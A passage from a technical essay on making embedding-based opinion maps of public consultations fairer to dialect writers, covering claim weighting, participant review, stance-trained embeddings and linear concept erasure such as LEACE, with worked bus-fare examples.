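
The correction is to give each claim a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of claims from that person. Every participant then has a total weight of 1, and the supporters' share returns to 40%. K-means can use the same weights when it forms the groups, by minimising

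J = Σ w‖x − m(x)‖²

where w is the weight of claim x and m(x) is now the weighted mean of its group.

In the Michigan project, the number of claims per person ranged from 30 (6% of the total) to 79 (15%), while an equal share would be 8.3%. Talk to the City sorts topics by the number of claims, so the topics that talkative people discuss can appear first. The institute says its reports also give the number of respondents who discuss each topic, which is a better measure of how widely people share a concern.

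Equal weights are unsuitable for some questions, such as how many people oppose the fare rise. If Dana made one claim opposing the rise and nine about other things, she would count as only a tenth of an opponent. An analyst should instead count each person who said they oppose it as one opponent, however many other claims they made.

Weighting the groups also leaves the earlier steps unchanged. UMAP normally treats all claims equally when it finds each one's neighbours, so 15 similar claims from one person can still form a separate group on the map. Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts, mainly for privacy. A consultation could use the same rule to mark such clusters for review, since deleting them would also remove rare views. Weights can't restore a claim that the model missed. If the model extracts only one of Dana's three points, that point gets her full weight, and if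 it extracts none, she doesn't appear on the map at all.

### Source quotes and participant review

A source quote lets an official compare a claim with what the person wrote. If Dana's dot is labeled with the claim that the fare should go up, an official who opens it can catch the error by reading the quote, "I don't want no fare rise", but only if they know that the two negatives don't cancel out. Software can check that each quote appears word for word in the comment, which catches invented quotes but not misreadings.

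Quotes don't directly show what the model left out, because an omitted point has no dot to open. The program could mark the parts of each comment that no quote covers, and the team could compare how much text is uncovered in dialect and standard comments. Some of the uncovered text will be greetings and repetition. But if the model consistently leaves more of the dialect comments uncovered, someone should read what it skipped.

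How well the model extracts claims from a minority's dialect is better checked on a separate sample of dialect claims, reviewed by people who know the dialect. A random sample of all claims would include too few of them. If a fifth of the claims come from dialect writers, a sample of 100 will contain about 20 of theirs, and a 5% error rate would produce only one error among them on average. If the reviewers find no errors in 60 randomly chosen dialect claims, the true error rate for such claims is probably below 5%.

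Participant review is a stronger check, because Dana knows what she meant. An online form could show her the extracted claims before she submits them and ask whether they are right and whether anything is missing. Asking about missing claims matters because the Michigan review didn't measure omissions. With about one claim per answer, as in Hiroshima, the review would take most people less than a minute.

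People who write letters or post on X never see the form where participants confirm their extracted claims, and people who find standard English difficult may accept a polished restatement that is slightly wrong. Errors would be easier to report if the form showed the original text beside the claims and let people correct them in their own words or tick "for" or "against". The team should also publish how many people in each group confirmed their claims, because a low overall error rate is weak evidence of accuracy for dialect writers if few of them took part in the review.

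## Embeddings instructed or trained to represent stance

Claim extraction changes the text before the embedding model processes it. Developers can instead leave the comments as they are and change the model so that its vectors depend more on what people support or oppose.

In the toy model where style outweighs stance, either of two changes would make Billy Ann's nearest neighbour instead of Clare. Raising the stance number from 1 to 3 makes the embedding more sensitive to stance and increases the squared distance between Ann and Clare from 4 to 36. Cutting the style number from 2 to 0.5 makes it less sensitive to style and reduces the squared distance between Ann and Billy from 16 to 1. If only the sensitivity to stance increases, Billy stays as far from Ann as before, so a map with more groups may still split the opponents by dialect.

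### Instructions, questions and transformations

The simplest design puts the same instruction, such as "Represent this comment by whether its writer supports the fare rise", before every comment and embeds the two together. Instructor (2023) and Qwen3-Embedding (2025) accept such instructions. Because the instruction is the same for every comment, it can affect the map only by changing how the model processes the words that follow. In *Answer is All You Need*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) doubt that it changes this processing enough, because human-written training instructions cover a limited range and a model may not follow a new one.

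Peng and colleagues' own model, InBedder, treats the instruction as a question and embeds the answer. "I love cats" and "I love dogs" get the same answer to "Do they love animals?" but different answers to "What animals do they love?" A language model takes in the question and the text, and the embedding is the vector inside the network at the point where it would produce the first word of the answer. Peng and colleagues trained the model on about 200,000 questions about paragraphs, after removing common words such as "the" from the answers, which left about three words per answer on average.

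If the question is "Does the writer want the fare to go up?", Ann and Billy should get nearly the same vector and Clare a different one. But a yes-or-no question leaves out everyone's reasons, so all the opponents would land in roughly the same place. A second question, "Why?", would recover the reasons, but Dana's complaint that the 14 is usually late would still be missing from both maps because neither question covers it.

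A short answer can carry little of a writer's style, but the vector from which the model generates it may carry more. Yang's classifier could nearly always identify a writer's dialect from a language model's vector at this stage. InBedder's training may weaken that signal, but Peng and colleagues did not test this. They also had the model write out its answer and embedded that with another model, which should remove more of the style. But a model that misreads "I don't want no fare rise" as support for the rise would still answer "yes".

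GSTransform, which Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, introduced, adjusts vectors that an ordinary embedding model has already produced:

1. A language model summarises a sample of 3,000 texts according to the user's instruction.
2. An ordinary model embeds the summaries, and k-means sorts them into 50 groups.
3. The language model writes a label for each group, using texts from inside and outside it as examples.
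4. The language model assigns one of these labels to each original text in the sample.
5. A training program learns a linear transformation that brings texts with the same label together.
6. The transformation then applies to every vector in the collection, without any further reading of the texts.

For each pair of texts at a distance D after the transformation, the training program adds D² to the loss if they share a label and max(0, m − D)² if they don't. A pair with different labels therefore adds nothing to the loss once the texts are at least m apart. A second term raises the loss if another linear layer can't rebuild the original vectors from the new ones. This protects general meaning, but it also encourages the transformation to keep whatever the original vectors recorded about Billy's dialect, perhaps on a smaller scale.

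GSTransform saves a lot of time on large collections. For 67,100 patents, it needed 87 seconds per new instruction once the ordinary embeddings existed, while InBedder needed 29,756 seconds. The saving mostly disappears in a consultation the size of Hiroshima's, which had 2,953 answers, because the language model would read all of them to build the sample. An official could then use the language model's labels directly.

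### Clustering results

Feng and colleagues compared the methods on three clustering tasks. The table gives V-measures, which run from 0 to 100 and are high when each cluster contains one label and each label appears in only one cluster. The New York Times score combines grouping by topic and grouping by place. The Amazon task separates reviews that contain a counterfactual statement, such as a wish that the product had been better, from those that don't.

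| Method | New York Times | Amazon reviews | MasakhaNews, by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, no instruction | 52.7 | 1.6 | 62.2 |
| BGE, no instruction | 55.9 | 0.1 | 47.1 |
| Instructor | 53.9 | 1.5 | 60.3 |
| InBedder, Llama 2 version | 72.7 | 1.4 | 61.1 |
| GSTransform applied to UAE | 73.7 | 34.7 | 63.5 |
| GSTransform applied to BGE | 75.6 | 33.0 | 63.4 |

On two of the three tasks, Instructor with instructions did no better than UAE, an ordinary model, without them, and on the third it did only slightly better. InBedder did much better on the New York Times articles, where the same texts have to form different groups for different questions. But it scored close to zero on the Amazon task, which is probably the closest to stance because it depends on how a sentence is put together and not on its subject. GSTransform's scores of 33 to 35 are a large improvement, though still far from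 a clean separation.

Much of GSTransform's success seems to come from the language model's summaries. Without them, its score on a collection of hateful and non-hateful messages dropped from 52.5 to 16.2, in a test of similarity rather than clustering. An error in a summary can therefore affect the map, as it can with claim extraction.

None of Feng and colleagues' nine datasets labels texts by stance or dialect, and their comparison doesn't include Qwen3-Embedding. A test that Peng and colleagues designed is closer to the case of Ann, Billy and Clare. It uses three utterances, the first of which shares its intent with one of the others and its emotion with the other. The model has to match the first utterance by intent under one instruction and by emotion under another. A model that ignored the instruction would give the same match both times, so its combined score could not exceed 50.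 On this material, Feng and colleagues report scores of 52 for Instructor, 90 to 93 for InBedder and 96 to 97 for GSTransform. The same test would suit consultations well if it used stance and dialect instead of intent and emotion.

### Earlier stance-trained embeddings

Researchers had been training models on stance labels for some years, mostly to classify texts, and found early on that such models can learn to rely on the tone of the words as a shortcut. Allaway and McKeown (2020), in *Zero-Shot Stance Detection*, counted positive and negative words in texts for and against various topics. Positive words outnumbered negative ones in 80% of the texts in favour, but negative words outnumbered positive ones in only 41% of the texts against. People often oppose one thing by praising another, as in "Keep our buses cheap". The two models in the study still relied on tone, and did better when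 tone and stance agreed.

In *TATA*, Hanley and Durumeric (2023) trained one embedding for topic and another for stance. For the stance embedding, they treated any two passages with the same stance as a positive pair, whatever their topics. A supporter of the fare rise would ideally land near a supporter of a new stadium, which is useful for a classifier but makes the embedding a poor map of opinions. Before training, Hanley and Durumeric used software to paraphrase each passage up to 16 times, which increased the number of examples from 13,477 to 743,644. The paraphrases keep the stance and change the wording, so the same method could in principle use versions of each passage in different dialects.

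The stance-aware sentence transformers of Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024) are closer to what an opinion map needs, since they return vectors for comparing opinions. The paper's title, *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, gives an example of a pair they should keep apart, two sentences that differ in one word but express opposite opinions. According to its documentation, the model may need more training to handle subtle differences in stance and texts with several arguments, both of which are common in letters to a council.

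### Searching for arguments on one side

The most detailed evidence on stance training comes from a search task. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) combines an instruction and a claim into a query, such as "Find statements rejecting" followed by "The bus fare should go up". The model embeds the query and returns the arguments with the highest cosine similarity to it. For a query with R correct answers, only the first R results are scored, and the wrong ones are classified by type of error. A stance error is an argument on the wrong side of the requested claim. The main kind of topic error is an argument on the requested side of a different claim.

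On claims held out of training, Qwen3-Embedding-8B made stance errors in 39.7% of its results despite the instruction. These claims had about as many arguments for as against, so a model that found the right claim but was unaffected by the instruction would have been wrong about half the time. Instructor-XL did only slightly better than that, with an error rate of 45.9%.

Sparacino and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on triplets in which the positive example took the requested side of a claim and the negative example took the other side. Qwen's stance errors fell to 2.0%. They also tried a reranker, a model that processes the query and each result together. It reduced the untuned model's stance errors only to 38.5%, and it raised the tuned model's errors from 2.0% to 35.3%.

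The improvement came with more topic errors, most clearly on a validation set of arguments written by GPT-5. Qwen's stance errors fell from 28.9% to 1.5% on this set, but its topic errors rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. Sparacino and colleagues call this "topical collapse", which is a strong term for an increase of this size. Topic errors rose from 8.3% to 13.6% if they include results with both the wrong topic and the wrong stance. The share of fully correct results rose from 62.8% to 84.9%.

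To see what had changed, they deleted one word of the query at a time and measured the effect on its similarity to an argument:

Δ(w) = similarity without w − similarity with w

Directional impact is the average of Δ over stance words such as "rejecting". If the query asks for statements that reject the fare rise, Clare's comment is a wrong result. Deleting "rejecting" should raise the query's similarity to her comment, so Δ should be positive. Δ should be negative for Ann's comment, which is a correct result. In the untuned Qwen model, the average for wrong-side arguments was only 0.036, so the stance words hardly mattered. Fine-tuning raised that average to 0.238, and the average for correct arguments was then −0.199.

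Claim sensitivity is the share of the query's total size of Δ, summed over all its words, that comes from the words of the claim. It fell from 75.2% to 64%, which is consistent with the model giving less weight to the topic. This measure is rougher, because a longer claim has more words to add up and deleting a word can also break the grammar.

### Balancing the training examples

The fine-tuning had used only negatives about the same claim, so the triplets gave the model no practice at telling topics apart. In the balanced version, a third of the negatives took the opposite side on the same claim, a third took the same side on a different claim, and a third differed in both side and claim. In a further version, Sparacino and colleagues replaced half of the opposite-side negatives with arguments that Gemini 3.5 Flash had rewritten to support the other side in similar words. Ordinary pairs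 of opposing arguments shared about 9% of their vocabulary, while rewritten pairs shared 59%. The greater overlap makes it harder for a model to learn accidental differences in wording.

The table shows the results on the GPT-5 arguments, with stance errors first and topic errors second.

| Training | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Instructor-XL | BGE-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9%, 5.6% | 32.8%, 7.5% | 29.2%, 12.6% |
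| Wrong-side negatives only | 1.5%, 12.9% | 4.5%, 22.7% | 3.2%, 27.1% |
| Balanced | 1.8%, 11.8% | 15.2%, 15.5% | 7.1%, 19.6% |
| Balanced, with rewritten arguments | 2.7%, 11.0% | 20.0%, 13.3% | 10.0%, 17.6% |

Balancing reduced topic errors in all three models. Qwen lost little of its gain on stance, but Instructor lost about half. Balancing worked better for Qwen on a larger set of 750 claims, where topic errors fell from 11.7% to 7.8%. Sparacino and colleagues suggest that the other two models lack the capacity to represent both stance and topic well. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is by far the largest of the three, but it also differs from them in design, so size may not fully explain its better results.

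### From search results to clusters

A search compares comments with a query that names a side, while clustering compares comments with one another. The tuned model can rank Ann above Clare even if their vectors differ only slightly, and the whole ranking can be perfect even if every opponent scores only slightly higher than every supporter. K-means can separate the two sides only if they are far apart compared with everything else that varies. If the squared distance between the average supporter and the average opponent were 0.01, splitting the comments by stance would remove 0.0025 of variance, a tenth of what the dialect split removed in the earlier worked example.

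Fine-tuning may well increase this distance, but Sparacino and colleagues did not measure similarities between arguments, cluster the arguments, or vary their dialect. Language models wrote the arguments in both validation sets. The tuned model might separate the two sides but still place Billy far from Ann.

The topic errors could matter less on a map than in a search, since everyone in the bus-fare consultation is writing about the same proposal. But a model that is less sensitive to topic may also be less sensitive to reasons, so opponents who cite early shifts, low pay or the missing route could end up in one large group.

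An official who mainly wants to know who is for and who is against could skip clustering. A program would instead compare each comment with two queries, one for supporting comments and one for opposing comments, and record which is closer. This is much more like the task the model was trained on, although someone would still have to check the method's accuracy on comments written in dialect.

### Training for the same facts in different styles

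Adeola trained a model for the other property, keeping texts together when only their style differs. Before fine-tuning, the model almost always ranked a near-copy with a changed fact above a faithful rewrite. Fine-tuning on 66,610 triplets trained it to rank the rewrite first. The resulting model is called FOF-80M, short for Focus On Facts.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of the same content in different styles | 0.79 | 0.96 |
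| Faithful rewrite preferred to near-copy | 0.42% | 29.37% |
| Nearest neighbours that share the text's source | 98.8% | 88.4% |
| Average similarity of contradictory sentences | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The last row suggests that most of the large apparent drop in sensitivity to style in the first row comes from a general rise in similarity. The squared distance between styles shrank by 79%, from 0.42 to 0.09, and that between contradictory sentences by 72%, from 1.40 to 0.39. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different collections. K-means gives the same groups if every squared distance shrinks by the same factor, so only the small difference between 79% and 72% would help Billy.

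The drop in the third row also counts against using the model for maps. The model places texts with the same content closer together but distinguishes less well between texts with different content. When a classifier used the embeddings to tell whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it, its accuracy dropped from 87% to 70%, so the model seems to have lost some of the information that stance depends on.

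Fine-tuning moved 98.5% of the test items in the right direction, but the near-copy still had the higher similarity score in about 70% of them. This model would therefore usually place a fare comment closer to an opposing comment that shares nearly every word than to a paraphrase of the same comment. It also lowers the similarity score when one text omits details that the other includes. Adeola describes an accurate summary of a football story whose similarity to the article fell from 0.91 to 0.45 after fine-tuning because the article contained more details. Similarly, a resident who makes one point in a sentence could end up far from a resident who makes the same point and three others in a letter.

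### An experiment with dialect comments

No study described here measured sensitivity to both stance and style on the same comments. The table shows why an experiment should report both. It uses invented squared distances and assumes that 20% of people write in a dialect, that opinion is evenly split, and that each side gives two equally common reasons 0.06 apart. In the last row, the reasons are also closer together.

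| Model | Distance between sides | Distance between dialect and standard | Two groups follow | Splitting each group again follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.10 | 0.16 | dialect | stance |
| More sensitive to stance | 0.40 | 0.16 | stance | dialect |
| Less sensitive to style | 0.10 | 0.04 | stance | reason |
| All distances cut to a quarter | 0.025 | 0.04 | dialect | stance |

The middle two models have the same ratio between their distances, and both look fine with two groups. With more groups, only the model that is less sensitive to style separates people by their reasons. The last model brings dialect and standard comments much closer together, as FOF-80M did with styles, but it produces the same groups as the untuned model.

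A suitable set of comments could start from ten local proposals, with four reasons for and four against each. The reasons on both sides should cover the same subjects, as Ann and Clare both mention low pay, so that a model can't infer stance from subject. Two people who write in a dialect and two who write standard English would then each express all 80 positions in their own words. They would write two versions of each position, one that rejects something ("Don't put the fare up") and one that favours something ("Keep the fare as it is"), so that a model can't succeed by tone alone. That makes 640 comments, 64 per proposal. Other speakers of the dialect should check that they can recover the stance and reason from each comment.

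For each proposal, the researchers would compute:

- the squared distance between the average supporting comment and the average opposing comment
- the squared distance between the average dialect comment and the average standard comment
- how often a comment is closer to one with the same stance in the other variety than to one with the opposite stance in its own

Averages of 32 comments differ somewhat by chance. To correct for this, the researchers should shuffle the labels many times, keeping each writer's comments together, and subtract the average distance this produces from the measured distance. They should then cluster samples with different shares of dialect writers and score how well the clusters match stance and, within each stance, dialect. K-means would work at this scale, but a fair test of UMAP would need several hundred comments per proposal.

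Instructed models should also be run with both correct and deliberately wrong instructions, as Peng and colleagues did, to show whether an instruction about stance has any effect. Fine-tuned models should be tested on proposals and at least one dialect that were absent from training, since a model could learn to ignore Glasgow spellings without learning to ignore those of other dialects.

The same comments could also serve as a template for a better training set. Sparacino and colleagues used opposing arguments as negatives, and Adeola used restyled texts as positives. A triplet with Ann's comment as the anchor, Billy's as the positive and Clare's as the negative combines the two. A model can place Ann's comment closer to Billy's than to Clare's only if stance affects its embeddings more than dialect does.

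## Removing style directions from embeddings

An analyst who can't retrain an embedding model can still edit the vectors it returns. Linear concept erasure applies the same linear transformation to every vector so that no linear classifier can predict a chosen attribute, such as dialect, better than chance. This method needs little computation and leaves the comments in their authors' own words. The main risk is that it removes any average difference between dialect and standard comments, whether it comes from style or opinion.

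### From group means to LEACE

Suppose four comments about a fare rise have vectors of two numbers. The first number is stance, 1 for the rise and −1 against it. The second is stance plus style, where style is 1 for dialect and −1 for standard English. A dialect comment in favour is therefore at (1, 2), and a standard English one in favour is at (1, 0).

The simplest correction is to label every comment, find the mean of each group and move both groups to the overall mean:

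x′ = x − (z − p)δ

Here δ is the dialect mean minus the standard mean, z is 1 for a dialect comment and 0 for a standard one, and p is the share of dialect comments. In the example, the dialect mean is (0, 1) and the standard mean is (0, −1), so δ is (0, 2). The correction subtracts 1 from the second number of each dialect comment and adds 1 to the second number of each standard comment. Both supporters are then at (1, 1) and both opponents at (−1, −1).

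*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which learns a transformation from a labelled sample and can then apply it to any vector, including those of unlabelled comments. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute to be removed, subtracts each vector's component along the classifier's weight vector, and trains a new classifier on what remains. It repeats this until the classifier does no better than chance. One round is rarely enough, because several directions may each carry part of the attribute.

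In the example, the best classifier in the first round subtracts the first number from the second, which gives the style exactly. Removing that direction puts all four comments on one line, but the dialect comments still lie further along it on average. A second round removes the line's direction too, which removes all the information about stance in the vectors.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed Mean Projection, which removes only the component along δ:

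x′ = x − δ(δ · x)/(δ · δ)

A single step makes the group means equal. In an experiment on gender in word vectors, this step was about as effective as 35 rounds of INLP at blocking linear classifiers, and it changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. In the four-comment example, it sets the second number to zero, which also removes the information about stance in that number.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, looks for the smallest edit that works. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that linear classifiers are reduced to guessing exactly when the group means are equal, which is the same as zero covariance between the label and every coordinate. They then chose a matrix P and a vector b to

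minimise E‖Px + b − x‖², subject to Cov(Px + b, z) = 0

where E is the average over all comments, so the first part measures how far the comments move. The solution is

r(x) = x − W⁺ΠW(x − μ)

Its symbols are:

- μ, the mean of all the embeddings
- W, a "whitening" matrix, computed from the embeddings' covariance matrix Σ as the pseudoinverse of Σ^½, which rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction
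- Π, the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the whitened embeddings covary with the label
- W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, which undoes the whitening

With two groups and an invertible Σ, this simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The fraction measures how much a comment resembles the dialect group after accounting for its other coordinates, and LEACE subtracts that fraction of δ from the comment. In the example, the fraction is half the result of subtracting the first number from the second. For the comment at (1, 2) it is 0.5, so LEACE subtracts (0, 1) and the comment moves to (1, 1).

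| Comment | Original | INLP, first round | Mean Projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect, for | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Standard, for | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Dialect, against | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Standard, against | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

In a case from the appendix to Belrose and colleagues' paper, with stance and dialect as labels, Mean Projection moves the comments by an average squared distance of 2, and LEACE moves them by 1. The squared distance between the average supporter and the average opponent starts at 8. Mean Projection reduces it to 4, while LEACE leaves it unchanged.

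The difference can be large in real embeddings. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left a classifier able to predict parts of speech better than guessing.

### Erasing the source of a text

Fan and colleagues tested whether LEACE improves clusters of texts from different sources. They used newspaper articles, summaries of congressional bills and executive orders, already labeled with one of 21 policy categories, such as education. They embedded the texts with ten models and ran k-means with 21 groups, before and after erasing the source from the embeddings. The table shows purity, the share of texts that belong to the most common category in their group, for five of the models.

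| Model | Bills and newspapers | Orders and newspapers | Bills and orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.346 → 0.507 | 0.329 → 0.463 | 0.391 → 0.448 |
| GIST-small | 0.380 → 0.549 | 0.421 → 0.515 | 0.422 → 0.513 |
| MPNet | 0.365 → 0.504 | 0.377 → 0.444 | 0.461 → 0.493 |
| E5-small | 0.260 → 0.414 | 0.289 → 0.290 | 0.319 → 0.422 |
| E5-large | 0.224 → 0.373 | 0.273 → 0.283 | 0.327 → 0.366 |

Purity rose for all ten models and every combination of sources, though only slightly for E5-small on orders and newspapers. Fan and colleagues suggest that the source signal was less distinct in that pairing. The clusters were still very mixed after erasure. Even at the best score, 0.549, 45% of the texts were in a cluster where another category was more common.

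Erasing language had a larger effect. Given a German or Italian summary of a Swiss court case, E5-large ranked the summary of the same case in the other language first in 17.5% of searches before erasure and 82.6% after. In these matching tests, erasure tended to help more when the first principal component, the direction in which the embeddings vary most, accounted for a larger share of the variance (correlation 0.79). The correlation was measured only on matching tests, so it may not hold for clustering.

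If it does hold, erasing dialect should help most in the consultations where dialect distorts the map most. But the study erased the source and language of texts, not differences in dialect among people answering the same question, so the gain from erasing dialect could be much smaller.

An analyst without labels could try deleting the first principal component. Fan and colleagues tested this on summaries of US Supreme Court cases. It helped some models about as much as LEACE did, but in some settings it was worse than no correction. In a consultation on one proposal, the main direction of variation may be the disagreement between participants, so deleting it could remove the differences that the clustering is meant to find.

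They also tested for side effects by applying erasers fitted on two of their collections to standard search and similarity benchmarks. No score fell by as much as 0.01. Deleting a principal component learned from the same collections did far more damage, and in one case cut MiniLM's score on a legal search task from 0.864 to 0.012. The LEACE result suggests that erasure does little general damage to the embeddings. It is weaker evidence about the collection on which the eraser was fitted, because the erased attribute may be correlated there with what people are saying.

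Fan and colleagues acknowledge this last problem, since their derivation assumes that content and the erased attribute are uncorrelated. They also report that other researchers had mixed results when they erased language. In their own tests, erasure gave no improvement on English news articles from dozens of sources, many with only a handful of articles each. A consultation with a few comments in each of many dialects would face the same difficulty. Merging the dialects under one "nonstandard" label would make the group larger, but if they shift the comments' embeddings in different directions, the average direction may not fit any one dialect.

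### When dialect writers hold different views

Erasure can go badly wrong, as in the bus-fare consultation with 180 comments. There, 80 people support the rise and 70 oppose it in standard English, while another 30 oppose it in dialect. Erasure gives the dialect comments the same mean embedding as the standard English ones. Because 80 of the 150 standard English comments are in favour, this mean lies 53% of the way from the standard English opponents to the supporters. The 30 dialect opponents therefore end up, on average, slightly closer to the supporters than to the other opponents.

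K-means with two groups would then put these opponents on the wrong side, because adding them to the supporters' group raises the sum of squared distances by 4.8 times the squared distance between the two standard camps, while adding them to the other opponents raises it by 6.0 times that amount. The map would show 110 people for the rise and 70 against, when in fact 80 are for it and 100 against. Before erasure, k-means separated the two sides correctly with the distances assumed in the earlier worked example.

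LEACE's smaller edits can't prevent this, because making the groups' means equal is enough to cause it. The damage is milder when the groups' opinions overlap more. In the 1,000-participant example, where support is 25 points higher among dialect writers, erasure moves them relative to everyone else by a quarter of the distance between the two sides. Most of them would stay with the people they agree with, but comparing the two groups' average positions would no longer show the 25-point difference.

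*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this conflict. In a consultation where dialect and stance are correlated, no transformation of the embeddings can give dialect and standard comments the same mean overall and the same mean within each side, while keeping the mean for supporters apart from the mean for opponents. If the dialect and standard means matched within each side, the group with the larger share of supporters would have an overall mean closer to the supporters' mean.

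They tested the consequences on chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of images without one. They measured detection by the chance that a classifier scores a random image of a collapsed lung above a random image without a collapsed lung, so guessing gives 0.5.

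| Embeddings | Detection of a collapsed lung by a linear classifier |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.907 |
| After LEACE | 0.731 |
| After task-conditional LEACE | 0.865 |

Task-conditional LEACE equalises the means separately within each diagnosis instead of over all the images. In a consultation, this would remove the average difference between supporters who write in dialect and those who write in the standard variety, and do the same for opponents, while leaving the gap between supporters and opponents alone. The analyst needs both dialect and stance labels to fit the transformation, but not to apply it.

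The advantage is smaller when the correlation is weaker. He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. In the most strongly associated third of these pairs, the average gap was 23 points, close to the 25 in the 1,000-participant example. For these pairs, comparisons between people who differed in the erased attribute lowered LEACE's score by only 0.031 to 0.039, and task-conditional LEACE avoided about two-thirds of that loss. Over all 85 pairs, the reduction in loss was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Because these tests used image classifiers, they are better evidence for the direction of the effect on an opinion map than for its size.

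The chest X-rays also show a risk of the simple subtraction of group means from labelled data. Among images with the same diagnosis, subtraction made the chest tube easier for a small neural network to detect than it was in the original embeddings. The bus-fare example suggests why, since subtraction there pushes the dialect opponents away from the other opponents and creates a new difference within one side.

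Task-conditional LEACE can't help with the 180 comments, because none of the supporters wrote in dialect, so there is no dialect difference to estimate on that side. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds a constraint to LEACE that preserves the covariance between the embeddings and a task label such as stance. This variant still makes the dialect and standard means equal, so the 30 dialect opponents would again end up closer to the supporters.

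### Estimating the direction from rewrites

Matched rewrites separate style from opinion. Someone who knows the dialect rewrites a sample of comments in the other variety without changing their claims. Averaging the differences between the embeddings of the two versions cancels out opinion and leaves an estimate of the shared style shift.

To use LEACE, the analyst pools both versions of every comment, labels each version by its variety and fits the transformation on this pool. Each opinion appears equally often in dialect and in standard English, so making the two varieties' means equal doesn't require moving opposing opinions closer together. The analyst then applies the transformation to the original comments. For the bus-fare consultation, the pool should include supporters' comments rewritten in dialect, even though no dialect speaker sent one in. A pool of only opponents' comments would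 contain no information about how supporters differ from opponents, so LEACE couldn't protect that difference.

If the dialect shift is at right angles to the stance shift, removing the dialect shift would put the 30 opponents who write in dialect close to the other 70. K-means with two groups would then find 80 participants for and 100 against.

The result depends on faithful rewriting, but a few errors are acceptable. If a language model mistakenly rewrites 3 of the 30 dialect comments as support for the rise, the estimated style direction contains 10% of the difference between the sides. The ordinary difference between group means contains 53%, so the rewriting method would be worse only if it reversed more than half of the comments.

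Subtler changes may be more common than reversals. If a language model makes every comment longer and politer while translating it, the estimated direction will include length and politeness. Erasing that direction could bring angry and mild comments closer together, which matters if officials want to know how strongly people feel. The analyst can measure the added length and politeness with same-dialect paraphrases, as in the earlier test of cluster placements, and subtract the average change from the estimate.

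Fan and colleagues' matching tests included up to 1,024 pairs of documents about the same event or case, though none were rewrites. Both sources covered much of the same content, so erasing the source probably removed little else, which may be one reason erasure did so well in these tests. This indirectly supports using paired rewrites. A stronger test would estimate a dialect direction from pairs about one proposal and check whether removing it also brings together pairs about another. A direction learned from tweets, for example, may fit letters to a council poorly.

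### What linear erasure leaves behind

Two groups of comments can have the same mean embedding but different distributions. Suppose 10 dialect comments lie one unit to the left of the standard comments and another 10 lie one unit to the right. The dialect and standard means are equal, so LEACE changes nothing. But each dialect comment's nearest neighbours are the nine others on its side, so UMAP, which builds its map from nearest neighbours, could still place the dialect comments in two separate clusters.

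In the face photographs, LEACE left strong nonlinear traces of the erased attribute. Linear classifiers detected the attribute in new images only slightly better than chance, with average scores of 0.538 to 0.554 for the four embedding models, but small neural networks scored 0.863 to 0.903. Both results are possible because LEACE guarantees protection only against linear classifiers, and only on the data used to fit it.

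A neural network can use differences that are too small to affect a map, so the problem for clustering may be smaller than these scores suggest. K-means is less sensitive to such differences than UMAP because it groups comments around means. Fan and colleagues used k-means, so their results don't show what would happen in a pipeline such as Kouchou AI's, which runs UMAP before clustering.

An analyst can check whether dialect comments still cluster together after erasure by looking at each one's nearest neighbours among comments on the same side. If 20% of that side's comments are in dialect, about 20% of the neighbours should be too. If the figure is 60% before erasure and 55% after, UMAP will build nearly the same network as before. The check should use the vectors as UMAP receives them, because rescaling them to length 1 after erasure can make the group means unequal again.

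Nonlinear erasure is possible but harder. *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a neural network to predict the attribute, moves each vector towards the point where the network can't tell the groups apart, then repeats with a new network. Unlike INLP, it can move different comments in different directions. Belrose and colleagues note that earlier nonlinear methods protected only against the kind of classifier used to fit them, and conjecture that full protection is infeasible without detailed knowledge of how the data arose. A more powerful eraser also has more ways to remove opinion if its training labels are correlated with opinion.

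### Labels and privacy

Fitting any eraser requires labels for the attribute it removes, as He and colleagues point out. A public body that wants to stop a map from grouping people by dialect must therefore first record who writes in dialect. It can ask participants, who may decline to answer, or use a classifier to infer dialect from their comments. Dialect classifiers make mistakes, and inferring dialect creates a record that participants never agreed to and that may suggest their ethnicity, class or birthplace.

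Those mistakes matter more in small consultations. With only 400 comments and vectors with as many dimensions as Hiroshima's, a linear formula can almost always reproduce any set of labels exactly, right or wrong. LEACE then gives the same result as subtracting the group means by label. If the classifier wrongly labels one of Ann's standard English comments as dialect, LEACE moves it away from the other standard comments by the full length of δ, creating the kind of separation it was meant to remove. For a new comment without a label, the score would be unreliable. Reducing the number of dimensions before fitting, or fitting on a much larger collection, would limit both problems.

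Paired rewrites also help protect privacy, because paid writers or volunteers can supply the pairs and the analyst can apply the resulting transformation to everyone's comments without labelling any participant. Checking whether the transformation worked still requires some labels, but these could come from people who agreed to declare their dialect, and the team could delete the labels after the check.

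Erasure doesn't make the participants anonymous, because anyone who opens Billy's dot can still see that he writes in Glasgow dialect. Publishing only the edited vectors would hide less than it seems to, given how well neural networks recovered the erased attributes in the face photographs.

### Learning to separate content from style

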